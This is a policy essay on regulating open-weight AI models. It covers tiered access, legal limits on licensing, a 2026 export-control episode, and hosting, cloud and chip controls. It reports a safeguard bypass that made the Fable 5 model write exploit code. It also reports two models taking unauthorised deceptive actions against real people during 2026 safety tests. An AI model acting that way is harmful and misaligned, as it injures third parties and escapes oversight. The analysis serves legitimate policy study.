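A regulator doesn't have to choose between publishing the weights to everyone and keeping them secret. In the scheme that Özcan and colleagues propose for the Centre for Future Generations, the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it:

- Most models stay open to everyone, and many existing ones need not be withdrawn.
- For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers can download the weights.
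- Other researchers can work with a risky model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without getting the weights.
- Some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Government institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds. A developer would make a safety case, which states exactly what is safe about the model and gives the evidence and reasoning. Özcan and colleagues want specialists in fields such as biology to help design the tests, and suggest the institutes work with security agencies that hold classified information about threats. They would like formal international standards eventually, but expect these to take too long to rely on now.

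Özcan and colleagues base their case for common thresholds partly on a comparison from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't show R1 was equally dangerous. But without shared tests, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

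The vetted tier is the least secure part of the scheme. Özcan and colleagues model it on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data. One leak of a model's weights is enough to make the model available to everyone. If each of 1,000 researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With 50 researchers it would be about 5%. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

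The sandbox is much safer because the weights stay on a controlled server. But like the partly withheld models described earlier, it is not an open-weight release, and it works best as a trial stage before one.

### How the test can fail

Testers can miss a capability because they lack the right data, tools or ideas. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, and they warn that gpt-oss might have dangerous abilities they didn't measure. Testers should miss less as they get more time and expertise, but many more people might find what they missed once the weights are public.

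Other problems are discovered only after a model is in use. In the Fable 5 case, the government had seen the model before release, yet reports that people could override its safeguards appeared within days. A proper open-weight test would have assumed that the safeguards could be removed, so this discovery wouldn't have changed the test's result. A new training method that greatly improved the model's hacking would have changed it, but the regulator could then only warn people and help them prepare.

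There may also be too few people able to do the work. OpenAI's test relied on the company's most effective training methods, and one of its biology tests used 12 experts with doctorates to set a human baseline. Computing is a smaller problem. If the computing for each full test cost $1 million, a regulator could examine twenty models a year for $20 million. But the people who know how to get the most out of models mostly work for the developers, so a regulator would have to hire them away, rely on outside firms or accept the developers' own results. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors, according to Just Security's article.

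Tests can cause harm. Nolan reports that in July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, two closed models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Testers of open-weight models also have to turn safeguards off, so they need to be especially careful about internet access.

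When a test wrongly clears an open-weight model, revoking the licence could stop the developer from distributing more copies and might deter it from being careless next time, but it wouldn't undo the release. Wrongly refusing a model is easier to correct, because the regulator can approve it a month later. This is a reason to err towards refusing a model that might be the first with dangerous capabilities, but not the many models whose equivalents people can already download.

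## Whether a government may require permission to publish weights

A regulator that refuses to let a developer publish a model's weights may have to defend the refusal in court. The legal question is most serious in the United States, where courts are unusually hostile to rules that require permission to publish. An American licence would have to contend with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and with the limits on what a federal agency can do without clear authority from Congress.

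### Bans on speech before it happens

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the lawsuits that AI rules might provoke and divide prior restraints into classic and administrative types. They favour restricting dangerous models, so their warnings about what courts might strike down deserve some weight.

In a classic prior restraint, the government forbids a particular publication, and it almost always loses in court. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw a test from that case: whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government did win in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen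 bomb. Then a newspaper published much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. A lawsuit over open weights could end the same way if a rival released an equivalent model before the judge ruled.

If weights count as speech, a licence to publish them would be an administrative prior restraint, in which officials decide case by case who may speak. Courts accept such schemes more readily, but they require procedural safeguards they developed in cases about film censors and parade permits.

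### The encryption cases

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether weights are. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, along with its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. He argued that the licence rules stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A federal court agreed with him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999. The panel held that cryptographers use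 source code to express ideas and that the licensing scheme lacked the necessary safeguards. Its ruling never became binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter that contained the code, but said he needed a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts judging the government's reasons for regulating a program should consider what the program can do. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

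Like source code, weights are files that anyone can post, researchers share, and computers run. But people can also read source code. Other cryptographers could study Snuffle line by line and look for mistakes, whereas nobody learns much by reading a model's weights one at a time, and Qwen3-235B has 235 billion of them.

Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, which the Bernstein ruling did not protect. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training but probably not the weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein takes much the same view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

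The comparison with object code is imperfect because most object code doesn't produce language, while a language model does little else. One essay in Lawfare argues on these grounds that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech". A developer could also rely on the rights of readers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, and a law that keeps the model from them makes that text harder to produce, much as a licence for printing presses would. However, Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that almost every justice in the NetChoice social media cases doubted that using AI tools to sort posts was protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights and outputs have some protection but lawmakers can still regulate them.

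The middle position looks the most likely to prevail. Mark and Scher show that since Bernstein, courts have mostly upheld rules about software without settling whether it is speech. One court let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors. Other courts upheld limits on computer files for making untraceable guns. The judges in these cases cared more about what the software did than about what it expressed.

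### What a court would ask of the licence

If weights have some protection, a court has to choose how strictly to examine the licence. Courts are more lenient with a rule that applies regardless of what people say, such as a ban on certain television advertisements after 10 p.m., and the government has to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. A rule that singles out a subject, such as a ban on pictures of cannabis, gets strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

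A licence that depends on whether a model can break into a simulated network looks like a rule about what software does, but one that depends on whether the model will explain how to culture a pathogen looks more like a rule about a subject. Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, so a court might also accept a danger from AI that isn't imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the risk of biological weapons more persuasive than the risk of humans losing control of AI.

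Narrow tailoring would be harder to show. A rule can fail strict scrutiny if it leaves out too much of what causes the harm. An American company refused permission to publish could argue, as critics of licensing already do, that the refusal protects no one when an equally capable Chinese model is free to download. The government could answer that argument well if the company's model were the first to reach a dangerous level of ability, but much less well once several others had been released.

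The procedural safeguards that Mark and Scher list would also shape the licence.

| Safeguard | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Developers know the tests and the pass mark in advance |
| A prompt decision | The regulator must approve or refuse by a fixed date |
| Review by a court | A judge can quickly examine a refusal, including any classified evidence |
| The burden on the government | The regulator must prove danger, and the developer need not prove safety |

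The last safeguard conflicts with most licensing proposals. Özcan and colleagues, like Mark and Scher, want developers to make a safety case. A law could still require the developer to supply evidence, as long as the regulator had to justify a refusal in court. The American framework for reviewing closed models would not meet the first safeguard if officials used it to refuse a release, because they had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October.

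A licensing requirement that applies regardless of content may not need all these safeguards, but Vagle's advice to include free-speech protections anyway is sensible, because a regulator of open weights has far more to lose in court than most regulators do. If a judge suspended the requirement even briefly, the developer could publish the weights, and the government would gain almost nothing by winning on appeal a year later.

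### Which agency has the power

No federal agency now has clear authority to license AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Two years later, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

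Mark and Scher find no existing law that would let the US government require permission to publish weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, and nobody challenged that use in court before President Trump revoked the order. But the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, so it is an odd basis for stopping a company from releasing a model's weights for free. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that the law should state plainly that the agency may restrict the release of open weights.

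Even with such a law, the agency would need time to write its rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex. The agency must answer the comments, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Full-length reviews and an ordinary comment period would take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. If training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, a compute threshold would be roughly three times too high by the time it took effect.

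This delay applies to the general rules, and the agency could still decide each application quickly. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, and rules that concern military or foreign affairs can skip the public comments. But if the agency hurries, courts may strike down its rules as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it hasn't explained them or has ignored important evidence. The agency would have to carefully justify any threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and revise it often.

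### Export control as a licence

The US government already has a licensing system that can cover AI models without a new law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology require an export licence. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

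These rules have a large gap for open weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that they exclude software already widely available to the public. The exclusion reflects the free-speech concerns behind the encryption cases. It is also practical, because requiring an export licence for a file that anyone can download would protect very little.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put weights on the export control list for the first time. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but kept the exclusion for published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are posted online. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, though Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced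 AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, companies no longer had to follow it.

Export controls might still apply in the short period between training and publication. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers because they are the technology itself. A company that uploads them to a public website gives the complete model to anyone abroad who downloads it. BIS could therefore try sending an "is informed" letter to a developer about to publish.

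The developer would reply that the exclusion protects publishing. The government could write an exception for weights, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s, but it would then face the arguments that Bernstein and Junger made. Comparing weights to object code helps the government under the First Amendment, but it could hurt the government under the rules on deemed exports, which leave object code out. A court that fully accepted the comparison might find that giving weights to a foreign colleague in California was not an export.

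### The June 2026 order

BIS first sent an "is informed" letter to an AI developer in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

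According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone.

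| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

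Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic called it narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models. If so, the government had required a licence for something that people could already do with a downloaded file. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and its test covered only the technique Amazon had reported, so it couldn't rule out another bypass that would unlock more of the model's abilities.

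The legal basis was weak. Commerce restricted all foreigners by citing a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence that names particular countries, including China and Russia. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce might respond that foreign companies can use those answers to train a copy, but under BIS's rules, merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

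No court ruled on any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion, which had employees in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Disputes over government licences for software often end without a final ruling. In Bernstein, the government changed its rules before the courts had finished with the case. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) records that the government later asked a Texas court to dismiss a challenge over 3-D gun files because the State Department had stopped regulating their export. When cases end this way, the government avoids a defeat and developers still don't know what it may legally do.

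The order still got results. On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). That day, another developer limited the launch of its new models at the government's request. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

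Critics mostly attacked how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic objected that the government hadn't followed a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress needs to act.

The case is strong evidence that the government can enforce a licence immediately, even on doubtful legal grounds, when one company controls access to the models. Every part of the remedy depended on that control, which let Anthropic turn the models off, restore access for some customers before others, and put a new filter between the model and its users.

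Published weights can't be switched off like this. If Anthropic had released Fable 5's weights on 9 June and people had downloaded them as often as the larger gpt-oss model, there would have been about 300,000 downloads before the letter arrived, many of them repeated or automated. Commerce could have done little more than order Anthropic to take down its own copy. To have the same effect, the letter would have had to arrive before 9 June, and Amazon's researchers hadn't reported the bypass by then.

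### The European Union

European law more readily allows governments to require permission in advance. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, but it expressly lets governments license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights also allows prior restraints, though it examines them with particular care. The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on expression to have a basis in law and be proportionate to its aim.

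The AI Act also gives the Commission power to restrict a model, so it would not have to stretch an older law as the Commerce Department did. Lawmakers would still have to amend the Act to require a licence for publishing weights. A developer could then challenge a refusal as disproportionate. Its best evidence, as in an American court, would be that Europeans could already download an equally capable model.

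## Stopping copies and limiting where models run

A regulator can't limit a published model through the developer alone. It has to use other control points, meaning people, companies or facilities that the law can reach and whose cooperation someone needs to spread or run the model. Which of these are the right chokepoints, as Khawam puts it, depends largely on how quickly people can copy the file and how much hardware they need to run it.

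| Control point | What a government could order | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove a model, or check who downloads it | Copies people already have, and sites abroad |
| File-sharing networks | Internet providers must block sites that list the files | Direct transfers, and users who disguise their traffic |
| Cloud providers | Stop offering a model, or turn away customers who run it | Private servers, foreign clouds and disguised copies |
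| Chip makers and sellers | Sell only to licensed buyers, or build controls into chips | Chips already sold, smuggled chips and ordinary laptops |
| Organisations that use models | Stop using a model | Anyone willing to break the law |

### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is based in New York, so American law can reach it easily. By 2025 the site hosted more than two million public models, according to Vinicius Santana Gomes's 2026 paper *The Open Weight Paradox*. A government could order the site to remove a model and every derivative that carries its name.

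Regulation could also restrict who downloads a model. Hugging Face already lets publishers gate their models by requiring users to log in, share contact details and sometimes wait for approval. This gives the publisher a list of names, but any approved user can post the file elsewhere. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify every user's identity, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

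Hosting sites have sometimes removed models on their own initiative. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a case from 2022, in which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. His chatbot posted over 30,000 messages on the board, and he put the model on Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive criticised it but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the one-click tools. The staff, who had no content policy for such a case, then decided to block it completely.

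Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy, but it also hosts the thousands of models described by Özcan and colleagues that have had their safeguards removed. When Gorwa and Veale were writing, neither platform law nor AI law clearly set out what model-hosting sites had to do.

When one site tightens its rules, users can move to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. Unlike a private policy, a legal order could cover both sites, but only if the government can enforce it against both.

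A host also has to recognise the banned model. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, and routine conversion to a smaller format changes most of the file. To find converted copies, the host would have to rely on names and descriptions or compare the weights. Someone could upload a banned model under a false name, though ordinary users would then have trouble finding it too. Takedowns are therefore likely to reduce downloads by casual users much more than downloads by determined ones.

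### Mirrors and file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent don't need a host. They split a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. A user needs only a short text code to join. The French company Mistral published some of its early models by posting such codes online.

A takedown can do little once people share a model's weights on file-sharing networks. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a popular tool for downloading it. GitHub removed the tool, but the weights stayed on file-sharing networks.

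Copying time follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

**seconds to copy = gigabytes × 8 ÷ gigabits per second**

A 500-gigabyte (GB) model, about the size of a compressed model with a trillion weights, takes about 67 minutes to download at one gigabit a second (500 × 8 = 4,000 seconds). A 15 GB model takes two minutes. At 100 megabits a second, the larger model takes about 11 hours, so someone could download it overnight.

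Suppose one person has the larger file, and everyone who has it sends it to one new person every 67 minutes. The number of copies doubles each time and reaches 1,024 after about 11 hours. A large hosting site distributes copies much faster because it serves many people at once. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 within 90 minutes. If a regulator gave a hosting site 90 minutes from the moment of publication, people with fast connections could have the whole file before the deadline.

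A government can have internet providers block the sites that list these files, and British courts often order such blocks. But a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, gets around most blocks, and people can also share the files on portable drives. Someone has to keep a complete copy of these large files online, so an old model that nobody cares about may become hard to find. That is unlikely to happen to a model that people want because it is dangerous.

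### How much hardware a model needs

Having the file isn't enough to run the model at a useful speed. The computer generally has to hold all the weights in fast memory:

**memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but people can usually cut this to 4 with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB and needs a server. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB and runs on a good laptop. Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its weights on each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the computer has to keep all 235 billion ready.

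| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine | Copying time at one gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 1,400 GB | One server with eight of the newest chips | About 3 hours |
| A model with 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | One server with eight H100 chips | 67 minutes |
| Qwen3-235B | 118 GB | One desktop with 128 GB, barely | 16 minutes |
| A model with 30 billion weights | 15 GB | A good laptop | 2 minutes |
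| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | 32 seconds |

The formula gives the minimum memory a machine needs. Just Security puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, and the published file takes up about 1,560 GB because some weights use more than 4 bits. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

The largest models in the table need machines found mostly in data centres. The smallest run on hardware that millions of people own, and nobody has a record of what they run on it. A rule on cloud providers can therefore affect most use of models with around a trillion weights, but almost no use of models with 30 billion.

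Enthusiasts and small organisations fall between the two. Nvidia sells a desktop computer, the DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory, and some owners have linked sixteen of them. Together they have 2,048 GB, enough to hold Kimi K3. At the launch price of about $4,000 each, sixteen would cost about $64,000, not including cables and switches.

People can also compress a model further. A version of the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 stored at roughly 2 bits per weight takes up about 340 GB and produces 7 to 10 tokens a second. That is fast enough for chat, but an agent would take three or four hours to write 100,000 tokens, a delay that someone searching a program for flaws might accept.

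#### How long a rule on servers would last

Small models keep improving, so the capability that needs a server today will eventually run on a laptop. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, in *Densing law of LLMs*, found that the number of weights needed to reach a given test score had been halving about every three and a half months. If halving continues at a steady rate, the wait is:

**months until it fits on a laptop = halving time × log₂(billions of weights ÷ 30)**

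For a trillion weights, log₂(1,000 ÷ 30) is about 5, so the capability is five halvings away from a laptop.

| Halving time | From 1 trillion weights | From 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| 12 months | 61 months | 79 months |

Another estimate is shorter. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single gaming graphics card were about nine months behind the best models of any kind. The largest open-weight models were also some months behind, so a rule on servers might delay access by only about half a year. Both estimates probably overstate the abilities of small models, whose developers may train them to do well on popular tests. Small models can also store fewer facts, so the delay could be longer in biology than in programming.

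For general capability, a rule on cloud providers might remain effective for six to eighteen months after someone publishes a trillion-weight model. It would need constant updating, because each new small model would offer some capability that the rule no longer covered.

### Cloud providers

Cloud companies sell access to named models that they run themselves, and they also rent out machines on which the customer decides what to run. A regulator would have to treat these two services differently.

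Hosting by a company is easy to regulate, because the company chose the model and can switch it off. It also accounts for a lot of ordinary use, since people reach the popular Chinese models on OpenRouter through hosting companies rather than running them on their own machines. Some of those companies rely on American equipment. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services behind America's advantage also help Chinese models spread. He sees this as a problem for American policy, but it also gives the US government some leverage over where those models run.

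Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to models, and that they drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. A company that serves an open-weight model can in effect treat it as a closed model for everyone who uses its service.

Controlling which models run on rented machines is much harder. A customer can upload the weights in an encrypted file under any name, and cloud companies normally promise not to look at customers' files. Scanning memory for banned models would alarm businesses that keep confidential data on rented servers, and small changes to the weights would defeat a simple scan.

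The amount of computing wouldn't expose the customer either. Eight H100 chips have 640 GB of memory, enough for a 500 GB model. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, renting them costs $16 an hour, which is an ordinary order. A model that uses 32 billion weights on each token needs about 6.4 × 10^19 operations to write a billion tokens. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for training a model with systemic risk, so a system designed to spot large training runs would miss it.

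Identity checks would be more practical. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The companies wouldn't know from this which model a customer was running, but investigators could trace the customer after an attack, and having to give a real name would deter some people. Someone could still use a front company or a provider abroad.

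### Chips

The US government already controls who can buy advanced AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a rule issued in November restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes these measures as limiting remote access to advanced chips and servers. Congress had been moving toward such restrictions since at least January, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

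The November rule was aimed mainly at Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that it closed a loophole that let them rent American chips in overseas data centres. A week later Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, along with an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, would widen America's expected 2027 lead over China in computing from sixfold to twelvefold. That could slow the companies that train most of the strongest open-weight models, but it would not affect the copies already in circulation.

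Controls on chips work much better against training a large model than against running one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but a user can run a trillion-weight model on eight. A smuggler who can't supply 2,048 chips may easily supply eight. Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for about 660 eight-chip servers.

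Gomes thinks governments should put controls into the chips themselves, because a chip is a physical object and a file isn't. One proposal, called FlexHEG, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the owner is following certain rules. Gomes suggests starting with three:

- Chips keep a signed record of large training runs.
- Models trained at roughly the scale of today's frontier run only on approved installations, and nobody can replicate them without authorisation.
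- Chips report to a licensing authority from time to time, and lose some of their capabilities if they don't.

Only the second rule would stop copies, but it would also end open release for the models it covered. People could still download the file, but they couldn't run or replicate it without permission. A developer would have to lock the weights to the approved chips before release, because older chips would run an unlocked file without a check.

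Older chips are the main practical obstacle. Gomes accepts that they will keep working for years, but argues that the rules could still cover a growing share of the total. This is reasonable for data centres, which replace equipment often, but less reassuring for a model that fits on a laptop, because almost every new computer would need the controls and the old ones would have to wear out. Current secure hardware is also too slow for large models because most of it relies on ordinary processors. Gomes cites tests in which graphics chips were on average twelve times faster.

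Governments could also misuse such controls. Gomes warns that they might spy on legitimate research or switch off computers for political reasons, and wants several parties to approve any use of the controls. Countries that fear a foreign government could switch off their chips might buy from other suppliers.

### Earlier attempts to suppress files

Courts and governments have tried to suppress popular files before, with similar results each time. The files stayed available, but ordinary use sometimes fell.

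| Files | Main action | Availability afterwards | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-decryption code, 1999 | Courts ordered websites to remove it | Very wide | Continued in free software, but a commercial product left the market |
| Music, from 1999 | Record companies closed Napster and sued users | Wide, on other networks | Halved in one survey, then partly recovered |
| Films in the UK, 2012–2014 | Courts had internet providers block sites | Wide, on unblocked sites | Little change after one block, but a clear fall after 53 |
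| Designs for 3D-printed guns, from 2013 | The State Department ordered their removal | Wide, on file-sharing sites | Rose from a low level |

#### The DVD code

In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two others released DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and a New York court ordered it to stop posting the program or linking to copies. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then people had put the code on hundreds of websites and printed it on T-shirts. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned a separate order because the program was so widely available that it was probably no longer a trade secret.

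The studios did better against companies. 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, had by its own account sold about a million copies when a court ordered it to stop in February 2004. It closed that summer. Free copying programs were still available, but shops no longer sold the software.

#### Music and films

Napster, the first popular service for sharing music, shut down in July 2001 after losing in court, and its users moved to other networks. In September 2003 record companies began suing individuals. The Pew Internet & American Life Project found that 29% of American internet users downloaded music in the spring of 2003, but only 14% did at the end of the year. The share rose to 18% by February 2004. Part of the initial drop may have come from people being less willing to admit downloading.

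Researchers have better evidence on blocking websites. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied British internet users after courts ordered blocks. When courts blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, most of its users went to other piracy sites. After courts blocked 53 sites in November 2014, affected users made about 22% fewer visits to piracy sites in total and more visits to paid streaming services. Blocking worked when it covered many sites at once and people had a convenient legal option.

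#### Gun designs

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted designs for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department, citing its export rules, told the group to take them down. Copies remained on file-sharing sites. When the government settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018, a judge in Seattle blocked the group from reposting the files, and its founder began selling them by mail. Export rules that took effect in 2021 require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, although published material is usually exempt.

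Printed guns remained rare for years, largely because early designs were poor and ordinary guns were easy to get in America. Better designs and cheaper printers then made them more common. Police in 20 American cities recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control. The orders may have slowed the spread of printed guns, but they didn't stop it.

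#### What carries over to weights

A 22% fall in visits helps a record company, because each casual user who gives up copying reduces its losses, but it does very little for a regulator worried about one terrorist.

Anyone with a home computer could play a pirated song, but most people have nothing that can run a trillion-weight model, which is about 100,000 times the size of a typical song file. Precedents such as music piracy are therefore a good guide for models that fit on a laptop, since a 15 GB file is as easy to copy as a few high-definition films. They make the largest models look harder to control than they are, at least until smaller models catch up.

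### What a ban would look like

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A government would have to choose among several possible bans, each aimed at different people.

The narrowest restriction would cover the government's own use. According to Tech Policy Press, the analyst Paul Triolo lists forms that an American order against Chinese models might take, including a ban on government purchases, pressure on federal contractors, a ban in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, a restriction on technology supply chains and a national emergency order. Officials can enforce the first two by reading contracts. A national emergency order could reach many more private companies, but officials would have to find out which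 companies were using the models.

A wider ban would forbid companies from hosting a model or selling access to it. This version best fits the available control points, because a few large companies would have to comply and outsiders could check whether they did.

The broadest restriction would make it a crime to possess a model file. In February 2025 the British government announced such an offence for AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. Almost no one has a lawful use for such a tool, so a possession offence harms few innocent people. Banning possession of a general-purpose model that is good at hacking could harm many more, since thousands of businesses might have downloaded it for ordinary work before the ban. Police would also have to search private computers to find it.

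### Whether a partial ban is worth having

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but proposes banning those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that this ban doesn't have to be perfect. Countries outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws, and he thinks gun bans have greatly improved public safety. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

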